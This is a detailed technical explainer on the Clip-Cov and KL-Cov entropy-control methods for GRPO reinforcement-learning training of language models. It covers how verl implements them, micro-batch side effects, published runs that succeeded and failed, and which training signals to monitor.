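Cui and colleagues report averages for the highest-scoring tokens but don't list the tokens themselves. The closest substitutes are two lists of unlikely tokens from other papers, which are rather different from each other. The unlikely tokens that Luo and colleagues' method selected from successful responses of Qwen2.5-32B prominently included "but", "instead", "should be" and "verification", words with which a model changes course or checks its work. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization* ranked frequent tokens by average probability. The most likely were operators, brackets and variable names, and the least likely were general words such as "output", "particular" and "location", which the paper describes as easy to replace without changing the meaning.

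The selection methods partly explain the difference. Luo and colleagues picked individual occurrences that were unlikely in context, which is closer to what the covariance score does. An average over all occurrences hides a common word that is only occasionally surprising. Lv and colleagues found that unlikely sampled tokens tend to occur where entropy is high, so many of the high-scoring tokens in failed responses probably also occur where several next tokens were plausible.

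Some of these tokens will be plain errors, however. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* sorts low-quality responses into those with formatting violations, those with garbled or repetitive text, and those that mix languages. A stray word in the wrong language is unlikely, and the response containing it may well fail. Because the score depends only on a token's probability and the result of the whole response, that word can get the same score as an "instead" that opened a reasonable but unsuccessful line of argument. Protecting the "instead" from suppression keeps a useful alternative available, but protecting the stray word only preserves noise.

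## Clip-Cov: dropping the gradient of selected tokens

Clip-Cov leaves a small random sample of high-scoring tokens out of each update. Every other token goes through the usual GRPO update.

### The procedure

Each update has five steps:

1. Compute the covariance score of every response token, using the policy as it stands at that moment.
2. Keep the tokens whose scores lie between a lower bound ω_low and an upper bound ω_high.
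3. Draw tokens at random from this window, up to a fixed share ρ of all tokens in the batch.
4. Set the loss of the drawn tokens to zero.
5. Update the policy on everything else, including the tokens in the window that the draw missed.

For a batch of N tokens, Cui and colleagues write the selection as

I_clip = ⌊ρN⌋ tokens, drawn uniformly from { i : ω_low ≤ score_i ≤ ω_high }

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Their settings are ρ = 0.0002, ω_low = 1 and ω_high = 5. Later papers tend to copy these values when they use Clip-Cov as a baseline, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) does.

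Clip-Cov calculates the share from all tokens in the batch, not only those in the window. Cui and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 256 prompts, or 2,048 responses, and made eight updates on them. If responses average 1,000 tokens, the batch has about 2.05 million tokens and Clip-Cov drops about 410 of them. Each update uses an eighth of the responses, so it covers about 256,000 tokens and drops about 51.

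Many more tokens than that are eligible. About 1% of tokens seem to score above 1, based on interpolating between the average scores that Cui and colleagues published for the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B. In this example that is roughly 20,000 tokens, so the draw selects about one in fifty of them.

### Two tokens in the loss

Suppose two tokens from failed responses each have an advantage of −0.94 and a probability of 0.05 under the current policy. The mean log-probability in the batch is −0.3 and the mean advantage is zero, so both tokens score 2.5 and fall in the window. Earlier updates on the same batch have already lowered both probabilities by 10%, so both ratios are 0.9. The draw selects only one of the two tokens.

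The token that the draw did not select has a loss of 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.85. Minimising this loss lowers the token's probability. Under plain gradient descent with independent logits, the token's own logit falls by 0.85 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.80 times the learning rate, before averaging over the batch. The other logits at that position rise.

The code multiplies the same 0.85 by zero for the randomly drawn token. That token contributes no gradient, so it doesn't lower its own logit or raise the others.

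Dropping a token's gradient doesn't freeze its probability, because updates on other tokens can still change it through the shared parameters. And if the policy produces the same token in the same context in the next batch, that token goes through the random selection again and will probably get a full update.

The dropped token still counts in the denominator when verl averages the loss over tokens, so the remaining tokens don't gain weight.

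### The equation and the code

In the objective that Cui and colleagues print, each token contributes r_t · A_t, its probability ratio times its advantage, unless it is in I_clip, in which case it contributes zero. This formula omits PPO's limit on the ratio for every token in the batch, but their pseudo-code includes the limit, so they apparently used it in their experiments.

Both methods have been part of verl since June 2025, according to PRIME-RL's *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025), the project page for the original code. Setting `loss_mode` to `clip_cov` turns Clip-Cov on. The loss for each token is then

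loss_t = c_t · max( −r_t · A_t, −clip(r_t, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A_t )

where c_t is 0 for a dropped token and 1 for any other. Apart from c_t, this is the PPO objective with its sign reversed, because the code minimises a loss. The upper and lower limits on the ratio are separate settings, so a developer can combine Clip-Cov with clip-higher.

| | Printed equation | Pseudo-code in the paper | verl |
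|---|---|---|---|
| PPO clip | Absent | Present | Present |
| Tokens that the PPO clip has already stopped | Not applicable | Eligible for the draw | Not eligible |
| How a token is dropped | Contribution set to zero | Loss detached from the gradient | Loss multiplied by zero |
| Fewest tokens dropped | 0 | 0 | 1, if the window contains any |

The second row matters because both kinds of clipping can apply to the same token. If the ratio of the unpicked token above were 0.75 instead of 0.9, it would be below PPO's lower limit of 0.8 and the token's gradient would already be zero. Dropping this token would change nothing but use up one of the 51 places. verl therefore gives such tokens a score of minus infinity, which puts them outside the window. At the first update on a batch, all ratios are 1, so the exclusion has no effect.

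Detaching a token's loss and multiplying it by zero have the same effect on training, since both remove the token's gradient. They differ only in the logged loss, which still includes the value of a detached token. A literal transcription of the pseudo-code would train exactly like GRPO, because it detaches the tokens with an in-place operation on an indexed tensor. In PyTorch, indexing with a list of positions creates a copy, so the operation would detach the copy and leave the original gradient intact. Multiplying by zero avoids this problem.

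When the code processes fewer than 5,000 tokens at a time, 0.02% of them is less than one token, so the minimum of one applies. The code then drops the gradient for a larger share of tokens than configured.

Switching from verl's standard loss to `clip_cov` has two side effects. First, it removes an additional cap, which drops the gradient of tokens with negative advantages once their ratio exceeds 3. Ratios that high should be rare, but the missing cap can also contribute to differences between runs with the two losses. Second, the logged metric `pg_clipfrac` changes from the share of tokens that the PPO clip affects to the share that Clip-Cov drops.

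### The upper bound

An upper bound is strange in a method designed to restrain outliers. The top 0.02% of tokens in Qwen2.5-7B had an average score of 5.654 at the first training step, so some of them, probably around half, were above the window and would have received their full update. Cui and colleagues don't explain this choice. They say only that both bounds are more than 500 times the average score, but the lower bound of 1 is about 330 times the 0.003 they measured.

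The bound can still be defended, because the score exaggerates the effect of very rare tokens. Suppose the possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.699, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.001, and the response fails with an advantage of −0.94. The formula that Wang and colleagues derived for a single sampled token gives the entropy change from penalising each of the two least likely tokens, in units of the product of the learning rate, the probability ratio and the size of the advantage.

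| Probability of the sampled token | Covariance score | Entropy change, first order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | −0.32 |
| 0.001 | 6.2 | −0.18 |

The rarer token has more than three times the score but lowers entropy by only about half as much. As a token's probability approaches zero, its score grows without limit while its effect on entropy levels off. Very unlikely tokens also include the most obvious errors, which training should suppress. Exempting these tokens from the draw therefore does less harm than you would expect from their scores.

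The argument doesn't cover every token above the bound. If seven of eight responses are correct, the failed one has an advantage of −2.47, and a token in it with a probability of 0.05 scores 6.7. That token isn't especially rare, but its score is high mainly because of the large advantage, which also increases the token's effect on entropy.

### Fixed bounds and changing scores

Both bounds are absolute numbers, so their effect depends on the scale of the scores. Some GRPO variants don't divide the advantage by the standard deviation, and verl has an option for this. With rewards of 1 and 0 and half the responses correct, the advantage of a failed response is then −0.5 instead of −0.94. A token in that response needs a probability below about 10% to score 1, compared with 25% under standard GRPO, so the same window catches fewer tokens even though the policy hasn't changed.

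Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon Perception-HD*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model that finds objects in images and has separate output layers for text and coordinates. Scores differed in scale between the two layers, so they kept the share at 0.0002 but gave each layer its own window, from 1 to 5 for text and from 10 to 50 for coordinates, based on the range of the highest scores early in training. The text window would have exempted every coordinate token scoring above 5.

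As the policy becomes more certain during training, it samples fewer unlikely tokens, and fewer scores reach 1. If the window contains fewer tokens than the quota, verl drops only those tokens. The quota is one token in 5,000, so this happens only when the policy is already very certain. Clip-Cov can therefore weaken when entropy is close to zero, which makes it better suited to preventing a collapse than to reversing one.

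In a related method, Wang and colleagues calculate how strongly each token would affect entropy. They set limits as multiples of the standard deviation of these values in the batch, so the limits widen and narrow with the values instead of staying fixed. The method drops every token outside the limits rather than selecting some at random.

The score can be replaced without changing the random draw. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) applies Clip-Cov to image generators, keeping the window and the draw but computing the covariance from a measure of perceptual diversity.

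### The dropped share and entropy

The main control is ρ, the share of tokens dropped. In Cui and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, dropping more tokens gave higher entropy. The entropy curves were less stable than KL-Cov's, so the researchers suggest KL-Cov may be preferable. They don't explain the difference, but the random draw may contribute, since two updates with identical scores can drop quite different tokens.

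Surprisingly, dropping the gradient of so few tokens makes a visible difference. Each draw misses about 98% of the eligible tokens and picks new ones, so the effect must come from slightly weakening the updates on the whole class, not from dropping particular tokens. Cui and colleagues instead conclude that a small number of "pivotal" tokens are crucial for entropy.

A rough calculation shows how that could be enough. In the example batch, the 410 dropped tokens would have an average score of about 1.6 and a total of about 670. That is only 0.4% of the total for the top half of tokens, but roughly a tenth of the batch's net total of about 6,100. In the theory, entropy falls in proportion to the net covariance, so it would fall about a tenth less at each update, and the difference could add up over hundreds of updates. This estimate is only suggestive, because the batch-wide covariance predicts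 entropy changes poorly from step to step.

In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account, Verma (2026) describes using the published settings on a different task, training Qwen3-4B as an agent that answers questions by searching over several turns. A constant entropy bonus had either failed to stop entropy collapse or made entropy explode, and clip-higher alone had only delayed the collapse. With Clip-Cov and clip-higher together, entropy oscillated less and less. Verma initially thought it had settled at 0.73, but by step 750 it was drifting down towards 0.64.

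Verma's explanation for this, that Clip-Cov works as a feedback controller, overstates what the method does, because it neither measures entropy nor has a target for it. It drops the same share of tokens whether entropy is rising or falling, unless too few tokens fall within the covariance window. Verma also describes Clip-Cov as selecting the top fraction of tokens by covariance, which is closer to KL-Cov, since verl's Clip-Cov draws tokens at random from the window. Verma's other runs were less regular. On a coding task, entropy moved unevenly, with some abrupt corrections, and in another run response length collapsed despite Clip-Cov.

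Verma's later default raises the share to 0.001 and lowers the bottom of the window to 0.6. At the example batch size, the larger share would drop about 2,050 tokens instead of 410. Verma recommends these settings only as a starting point to check on each new task.

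## KL-Cov: penalising movement on selected tokens

KL-Cov keeps the gradient of every token. On the tokens with the highest covariance scores, it adds a penalty for any change in the token's probability, up or down, since the rollout policy generated the batch.

### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For the rollout policy and the current policy at one position, it is

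KL(π_old ‖ π) = Σ_v π_old(v) ln( π_old(v) / π(v) )

summed over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the earlier example of suppressing a rare token, the probabilities went from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.777, 0.173 and 0.050, which is a divergence of 0.025 nats. The order of the two distributions matters: with the roles swapped, the result is 0.021.

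When Schulman and colleagues introduced the PPO clip, they also tried a KL penalty as an alternative. The penalty applied to every token, and they adjusted its weight after each policy update to keep the divergence near a target. It did worse than the clip in their experiments, and they included it mainly as a baseline. KL-Cov also uses a KL penalty, but keeps the weight fixed and applies the penalty to very few tokens.

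### The procedure

Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the covariance score of every response token under the current policy.
2. Rank the tokens by score and select the top share k.
3. Add a penalty with weight β to the loss of the selected tokens.
4. Update the policy on all tokens.

Cui and colleagues write the objective, which training maximises, as

r_t · A_t for most tokens

r_t · A_t − β · KL(π_old ‖ π) for the selected tokens

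The experiments use a β of 1 for both model sizes, and a k of 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0002 for Qwen2.5-32B. In the example batch from the previous section, where each update covers about 256,000 tokens, these k values select about 512 tokens for the 7B model and 51 for the 32B model. The default k in verl is 0.0002, so reproducing the 7B runs requires raising it tenfold.

Unlike Clip-Cov's selection, KL-Cov's has no upper bound, so it includes the extreme outliers that Clip-Cov exempts. It also depends only on rank, so it selects the same share of tokens when scores shrink late in training, whereas Clip-Cov's window may then contain too few tokens to fill its quota.

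At the 7B setting, the tokens KL-Cov selects also account for much more of the covariance than those Clip-Cov drops. At the first training step, the scores of KL-Cov's tokens, the top 0.2%, add up to about twice the net total for the batch, compared with roughly a tenth of it for Clip-Cov's. These figures are only a rough guide to the effect on entropy, because KL-Cov changes the updates on its selected tokens without removing them.

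### The anchor is the rollout policy

The rollout policy is at most a few updates old, and a new copy replaces it at the next batch. KL-Cov therefore limits how far the policy moves within a batch, but not over a whole run. A KL penalty towards the original model, by contrast, pulls the policy back throughout training.

Even a penalty toward such a recent policy can affect training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline for small models trained from scratch combines the PPO clip with a KL penalty toward the rollout policy on every token, weighted at 0.04. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, and its error rose during training. The paper attributes the benefit to keeping the policy close to the data when it trains on the same batch several times.

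### The code uses a different penalty

Neither the pseudo-code that Cui and colleagues published nor the version in verl computes the KL divergence. Both use the absolute change in the sampled token's log-probability:

loss_t = −r_t · A_t + β · |ln π(y_t) − ln π_old(y_t)|

The difference of log-probabilities is ln r_t, so the penalty is β times |ln r_t|. Joarder and colleagues also write the loss this way and describe the penalty as a surrogate for the KL divergence.

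The absolute change in log-probability takes little compute, because the training code already has both log-probabilities, while the exact divergence needs the full distribution over the vocabulary. But the absolute change is a far stronger penalty. If a token's probability falls from 0.05 to 0.045 and the other tokens gain in proportion, the exact divergence is 0.00028 nats and the absolute change is 0.105, about 375 times as large.

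The gradients differ almost as much. With β = 1 and plain gradient descent on independent logits, the exact divergence would raise the token's logit by 0.005 times the learning rate, compared with 0.955 times for the absolute change. For an advantage of −1, the ordinary GRPO term lowers the same logit by 0.86 times the learning rate, so the absolute change outweighs it, whereas the exact divergence would hardly affect the update. Implementing the printed equation literally, with the published weight, would therefore give a much weaker method.

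The push from the exact divergence fades as the movement gets smaller, while the push from the absolute change is the same size for any nonzero movement. For example, the absolute change pushes as strongly at a ratio of 0.999 as at 0.9.

### The gradient on a selected token

When ln π(y_t) changes, r_t changes in proportion to r_t itself, and |ln r_t| changes by plus or minus the same amount. Gradient descent on the loss therefore pushes the token's log-probability by

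push = A_t · r_t − β · sign(ln r_t)

where the sign is +1 if the token has become more likely since the batch was generated, −1 if it has become less likely, and 0 if nothing has changed. The table gives four cases with β = 1.

| Advantage | Ratio | Push without penalty | Push with penalty | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.90 | +0.10 | Rises back |
| −1.5 | 0.9 | −1.35 | −0.35 | Falls more slowly |
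| −1 | 1.1 | −1.10 | −2.10 | Falls faster |
| +1 | 1.1 | +1.10 | +0.10 | Rises more slowly |

The first two rows are the most relevant, because extreme scores belong mostly to unlikely tokens in failed responses. The penalty reverses the fall if β exceeds the size of the advantage times the ratio, and only slows it if β is smaller. In groups of eight with at most four correct responses, the wrong ones have advantages between −0.35 and −0.94, so with β = 1 the penalty always reverses the fall once a token has lost probability. If seven of eight are correct, the wrong response has an advantage of −2.47, and at a ratio of 0.9 the penalty only weakens the push from −2.2 to −1.2.

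If training updated the same token repeatedly, its ratio would settle where the penalty balances the push from the advantage, at β divided by the size of the advantage. For an advantage of −1.5 that is 0.67, and for −2.47 it is 0.40. Both are below PPO's usual lower limit of 0.8, so KL-Cov would let these tokens' ratios fall further than the clip does. However, the clip only stops pushing the ratio down, whereas the penalty pushes it back up if it falls below the balance point.

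In the runs of Cui and colleagues, tokens don't reach that point, because each response is used in only one of the eight updates on its batch. Any change in a token's probability before that update comes from updates on other responses, through the shared parameters, and can be in either direction. If the token has become more likely, the penalty adds to its suppression, as in the third row of the table.

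Tokens that have already lost probability are more likely to be selected, because the selection uses current log-probabilities and a token in a failed response scores higher as its probability falls. This makes the penalty's upward and downward pushes less likely to cancel out, which probably explains why it protects rare tokens on balance. That explanation is an inference from the formula, and the published results do not show which way the selected tokens had moved.

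### No PPO clip on any token

The KL-Cov loss in verl, like the published pseudo-code, doesn't apply the PPO clip to any token. The upper and lower limits on the ratio therefore have no effect in this mode, so a developer can't combine KL-Cov with clip-higher just by changing the settings, the way they can with Clip-Cov.

This means that switching from GRPO to KL-Cov makes two changes at once, and the missing clip can affect entropy too. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four updates per batch and included a run that only removed the clip, which helps to separate them:

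| Training method | Reported entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| GRPO with the standard clip | 0.018 |
| GRPO without the clip | 0.067 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 |

Removing the clip accounts for a little over a quarter of the difference between GRPO and KL-Cov. The rest presumably comes from the penalty, although these are single runs and the two changes may interact.

Training without a clip is most dangerous for rare tokens in successful responses. The gradient on such a token is weighted by A_t · r_t, which grows as the token becomes more likely. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 can in principle reach a ratio of 100. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because these tokens have negative scores and rank at the bottom.

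*MOER* (2026) reports that training can become unstable without the clip. LUFFY, a method that mixes expert solutions into the training data and removes the clip, became unstable late in training with two updates per batch. With four, it collapsed midway, with accuracy falling and entropy exploding. The MOER method, which clips the ratio for tokens that the model generated itself, stayed stable in both settings. LUFFY is only loosely comparable to KL-Cov because it uses expert data, and Jin and colleagues had no such trouble without a clip at four updates per batch. They conclude that removing the clip is safe when the number of updates is small. Cui and colleagues made eight updates per batch and still got steadier entropy curves with KL-Cov than with Clip-Cov, so the missing clip doesn't seem to have hurt their runs.

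Joarder and colleagues use a more cautious version, applying the penalty to the selected tokens and keeping the standard clip on all the others.

### No effect without repeated updates

The penalty has no effect on the first update on a batch, because every ratio is 1, so every ln r_t is 0, and PyTorch's gradient for the absolute value at 0 is 0. With eight updates per batch, the penalty is inactive for the first eighth of the responses. With one update per batch, it is inactive for the whole run, and KL-Cov trains exactly like GRPO, whatever the values of k and β. Clip-Cov still works with one update per batch, because it needs only the scores to drop a token's gradient.

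This follows from the code, and measurements of the same quantities in other work agree with it. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains interactive agents with one update per batch, found in its logs that the ratios were exactly 1, clipping never took effect, and the measured KL divergence was exactly 0. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), GRPO with one update per batch improved at first and then collapsed, which the paper attributes to having no working limit on how far the policy moves.

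Training with a single update per batch still requires entropy control. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, entropy collapsed with one update per batch much as it did with eight. A developer who turned on KL-Cov with a single update would see the same collapse and might wrongly conclude that penalising high-covariance tokens doesn't work.

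Splitting each batch into two updates would activate the penalty for half of the responses. Even a small movement would be enough, because the strength of the push doesn't depend on the size of the movement. *Explore More, Drift Less* points out that the split also doubles the number of optimiser steps and makes each gradient noisier, because each step averages over half as many responses. A fair test of KL-Cov in this setting therefore needs a GRPO baseline with the same split.

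Another option is to separate the anchor from the policy that generates the data. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a method that holds an anchor policy fixed for several updates but generates new responses from the current policy before each one. The penalty still has an effect because the anchor is older than the current policy. KL-Cov could work the same way, but the training code would have to store the anchor and run it on every new batch. The version in verl can't do this without changes because it uses the same stored log-probabilities for the ratio and the penalty.

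The argument also assumes that the code computes both log-probabilities in the same way. Generation software often uses different numerical precision from training software. If π_old came directly from the generation software, rounding differences would make ln r_t slightly different from zero even before the first update. The penalty's gradient would then have its full magnitude, and its direction would depend only on rounding error.

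### The penalty weight

In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that a larger β gave higher entropy. The gradient formula suggests that this is because, among tokens that have lost probability, a larger β reverses more of the falls that a smaller β would only slow. With groups of eight, any β above 2.47 would reverse the fall of every selected token. In their main comparison, KL-Cov's entropy was more than ten times GRPO's by the time GRPO's had levelled off.

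Joarder and colleagues found much less sensitivity to the weight. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B without checked answers, rewarding the model's own confidence and agreement between responses. They selected the top 2% of tokens and attribute that share to Cui and colleagues, but it is ten times the published share for the 7B model and a hundred times the share for the 32B model. Runs with β at 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.1 all stayed stable through step 280, and at step 160 their accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, were within three percentage points of each other. A run without KL-Cov collapsed at around step 240.

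The result for the smallest weight is hard to attribute to the penalty. With β = 0.0005, an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 0.9, the penalty changes the push only from −0.9 to −0.8995. Removing the clip from the selected tokens isn't an obvious explanation either, since it allows more suppression of rare tokens in failed responses. Each configuration had only one run, so some of the difference between collapse and stability may be chance.

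## Configuring and monitoring a run

With a single update per batch, KL-Cov's penalty has no gradient, so only Clip-Cov can affect training. With several updates, both methods work. Cui and colleagues got steadier entropy curves with KL-Cov, but in the standard code it also removes the PPO clip. Clip-Cov keeps the clip, so it is safer when the policy changes a lot within each batch, for instance because the batch gets many updates or includes responses from another model.

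In verl, the number of updates per batch is the batch size divided by `ppo_mini_batch_size`, times `ppo_epochs`, the number of passes over the batch. Cui and colleagues made eight updates on each batch of 256 prompts, which requires a mini-batch of 32 prompts. The sample configuration in verl has a mini-batch of 256. A developer who copies the batch size but doesn't change the mini-batch size gets only one update per batch. KL-Cov then trains exactly like GRPO, and no error message appears.

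KL-Cov's penalty was probably inactive in one published comparison. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 examples from medicine, physics or coding, plus 384 commonsense questions. They used KL-Cov as a baseline and concluded that it does little against entropy collapse when data are scarce. But their batch and mini-batch sizes were both 128, so they made only one update per batch unless they made several passes. Their scores are consistent with an inactive penalty. KL-Cov averaged 44.0% in medicine, 35.6% in physics and 38.6% in coding, compared with 43.0%, 35.3% and 37.4% for a run on the same kind of data mix with no entropy method. Differences that small could be chance, so the experiment is weak evidence of how KL-Cov performs with few examples.

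### Starting values

The defaults in verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language settings reference, match the published values for Clip-Cov but are much weaker for KL-Cov. The default KL-Cov penalty weight, `ppo_kl_coef`, is 0.1, a tenth of the published weight, and the default share of tokens penalized is a tenth of the share in the published 7B runs. The loss function in verl falls back to a weight of 1 only if the configuration leaves the value empty, so the function's description is misleading on this point.

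The default penalty weight of 0.1 can merely slow a token's fall in probability where the published weight of 1 would reverse it. In a group of eight with one correct response, each wrong response has an advantage of −0.35, the smallest magnitude a wrong response can have. For a selected token in a wrong response at a ratio of 0.9, the push on its log-probability is −0.32 without a penalty, −0.22 with a weight of 0.1 and +0.68 with a weight of 1. The default matters even less when the advantage is larger in magnitude. It is best to set both values explicitly.

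### The micro-batch effect

A GPU rarely has enough memory for a whole mini-batch of long responses, so the training code splits the mini-batch into micro-batches, computes the gradient for each, and adds the gradients together before updating the parameters. verl's *PPO Ray Trainer* does this inside the function that updates the policy. In ordinary GRPO, the split doesn't affect the clipped loss, because each token's loss depends only on its own probability and an already computed advantage. verl's documentation accordingly treats micro-batch size as a setting that shouldn't affect the algorithm's behavior.

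In Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, a token's covariance score also depends on the other tokens. Both loss functions in verl compute the two means used in the score, and the number of tokens to select, from the data passed to them. KL-Cov ranks only those tokens. The functions use information about the full batch only when they average the loss, so each selection is made within one micro-batch on one GPU.

One consequence is a rounding error. Both functions round the number of tokens down, but to no less than one. For a share of 0.0002, or 0.02%, this gives:

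| Response tokens in the micro-batch | 0.02% of them | Tokens selected | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.05% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.02% |
| 8,000 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.0125% |
| 16,000 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.019% |

Because of rounding, Clip-Cov can select 2.5 times the intended share of tokens in a micro-batch of 2,000 tokens, and almost 40% too few in one of 8,000. It selects nothing if its window is empty. In the earlier example, each update covers 256 responses of about 1,000 tokens and should drop 51 tokens. It would drop 32 with eight responses per micro-batch, as in verl's sample configuration, and could drop 128 with two. Rounding hardly matters for KL-Cov at a share of 0.002, which selects 16 tokens out of 8,000.

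Using local means can cause a larger problem. If a micro-batch contains a single response, every token's advantage equals the mean, so every score is zero. Clip-Cov then drops no tokens, while KL-Cov still selects some, arbitrarily, because their scores are tied. This can easily happen with long responses. verl's alternative way of forming micro-batches limits the number of tokens in each, to 16,384 in the sample configuration, so a 10,000-token response will often be the only one in its micro-batch.

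Averaging over two responses is not much better. Suppose both failed, are equally long, and have advantages of −0.35 and −2.47, so the local mean is −1.41. Suppose also that the mean log-probability is −0.3 and each response contains a token with probability 0.05. With a mean advantage of zero, as in a large batch, these tokens would score +0.9 and +6.7. With the local mean, they score −2.9 and +2.9. The first token now has a negative score, as an unlikely token from a successful response would, and the second has moved from above Clip-Cov's window to inside it.

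Two teams with identical algorithm settings can therefore train differently because one has less GPU memory. The published shares may also be inexact, since verl adapted both functions from the original code. The simplest fix is to make micro-batches as large as memory allows, with at least several responses to different prompts, and to report their size. A more thorough fix would be to use the stored advantages and log-probabilities to compute both means over the whole batch before the first update. The log-probabilities would be slightly out of date by the last update, but this should cause much less error than averaging over two responses.

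### A run in which entropy settled

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives more detail on the search agent described earlier. In the first of the agent's five versions, before any attempt to control entropy, it fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The fifth version used Clip-Cov and an upper clipping limit of 1.28, without an entropy bonus, and its entropy drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64.

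The drift did no visible harm. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on Natural Questions and 5.6 on TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. But these validation sets had only about 36 questions each, so the gains are about three questions and two, and the margin of error is about 16 points either way. With 500 questions per set, the step-750 scores were lower, at 55.6% instead of 66.7% on TriviaQA and 35.0% instead of 41.7% on Natural Questions. The overall average also differed between two evaluations with 500 questions per dataset, at 30.8% in one and 23.1% in the other. The fifth version was still the best of its family in both.

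It is unclear how much of the stability came from Clip-Cov. Verma also trained a version without it, keeping a reward that gives credit for good search behaviour only when the answer is right. That run also avoided collapse, though its accuracy fluctuated and it got worse at questions that need several linked searches. A run that rewarded only the overlap with the correct answer collapsed, and Verma stopped it at around step 600. The reward design may therefore explain much of the stability. The entropy curves in the book's overview chart of the five versions are also mostly interpolated, with only the endpoints and one peak taken from logs.

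### A run that failed

Yu and colleagues had the opposite experience with Clip-Cov on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of added parameters, for one pass over 8,000 problems, with eight responses per problem. A response earned a reward only if its boxed final answer was correct. At step 3,600 the model solved 60.8% of MATH500 (the results table gives 72.8%). By step 4,000 it solved 0.2%, and it never recovered. Over the same period, responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that contained a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

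Around the time of the failure, most updates had no variation in reward and dropped no tokens. When every response in an update fails, all advantages and covariance scores are zero, so no tokens fall in Clip-Cov's window to be dropped. Zero advantages also remove the GRPO gradient, so training can't teach the model to finish its answers again unless it happens to produce a correct one.

The initial cause of the failure is unknown. GRPO and the other four objectives that Yu and colleagues tested at this size did not fail this way, but one run of each is not enough to attribute the failure to Clip-Cov. Small batches may have contributed. One pass over 8,000 problems took more than 4,000 steps, so unless training reused batches, each step covered fewer than two problems on average, compared with 32 per update in the runs of Cui and colleagues. With so few problems, it is far more likely that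 every response in an update fails, and the means used to compute the covariance scores are very noisy.

### Training without checked answers

Joarder and colleagues used KL-Cov without verifiable rewards, instead rewarding the model's confidence and the agreement among its seven responses to a problem. These rewards favour answers the model is already likely to give, so they push entropy down more strongly than rewards based on checked answers do. There is also no answer key to show when the responses agree on a wrong answer. The main runs applied a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 to the 2% of tokens with the highest covariance.

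Without KL-Cov, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. With KL-Cov, the model still had 89% of its peak accuracy at step 340. The 3-billion-parameter model kept 95% of its peak. Joarder and colleagues also report that a 7-billion-parameter model kept 100% and Qwen3-1.7B-Base kept 98%. But those runs ended at steps 240 and 200, before Qwen2.5-1.5B had collapsed without KL-Cov, so they are weak evidence that KL-Cov helps.

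An inactive penalty would also explain why its weight made so little difference in these experiments. Anyone repeating them should first check that the probability ratios move away from 1. When Joarder and colleagues added KL-Cov to training with checked answers, they saw only a modest gain.

### What to log

These runs failed in different ways, and no single measurement would have caught them all.

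| Signal | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | Falls to near zero, or climbs while accuracy falls | Too little variety, or incoherent text |
| Share of prompts with both correct and wrong responses | Falls steadily | Fewer prompts contribute a gradient |
| Response length | Jumps, shrinks sharply or reaches the limit | Rambling, or short template answers |
| Share of responses with a final answer | Falls | The model fails regardless of its reasoning |
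| Share of tokens selected | Zero, or far from the configured share | Empty window, or micro-batch rounding |
| Mean absolute change in log-probability | Exactly zero | KL-Cov's penalty is inactive |

Entropy alone is not a reliable sign of whether a run is failing. When Joarder and colleagues rewarded only confidence, entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 nats by step 60 and responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. When they rewarded only agreement, GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140, while entropy and response length rose. An alarm for low entropy would have missed the second failure. Verma also reports low-entropy runs of a different algorithm in which the model was still improving.

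In runs that filter out all-correct and all-wrong prompts, every remaining prompt has mixed results, so the share of mixed prompts is only useful if measured before filtering. The all-correct and all-wrong shares should also be tracked separately. A rise in all-correct prompts may just mean that the problems have become too easy, whereas a rise in all-wrong prompts was part of the failure that Yu and colleagues saw.

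For Clip-Cov, the `pg_clipfrac` value that verl logs should be close to 0.0002 at the published settings. A value of 0.0005 suggests micro-batches of about 2,000 tokens, and zero means that no token's covariance reached the window. KL-Cov has no such metric, so a developer has to add a count of selected tokens, ideally with their advantages and whether each has gained or lost probability. Both methods log `ppo_kl`, but under Clip-Cov it is an average in which rises and falls in log-probability cancel out, while under KL-Cov it is the average absolute change. A higher value after switching to KL-Cov therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the policy is changing more.

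For agents, the number of search turns per question is another signal to monitor. In four of Verma's failed runs, it became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell. As a rule of thumb from these runs, Verma suggests setting an alarm at 1.5 times the usual number of turns. All four runs used the same experimental reward scheme, so the lead time may well be different in other setups.

### When to change a value or stop

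Runs without Clip-Cov or KL-Cov lose most of their entropy in the first few hundred steps, so that is the time to adjust settings. A short GRPO run with the same batch and micro-batch sizes gives a baseline.

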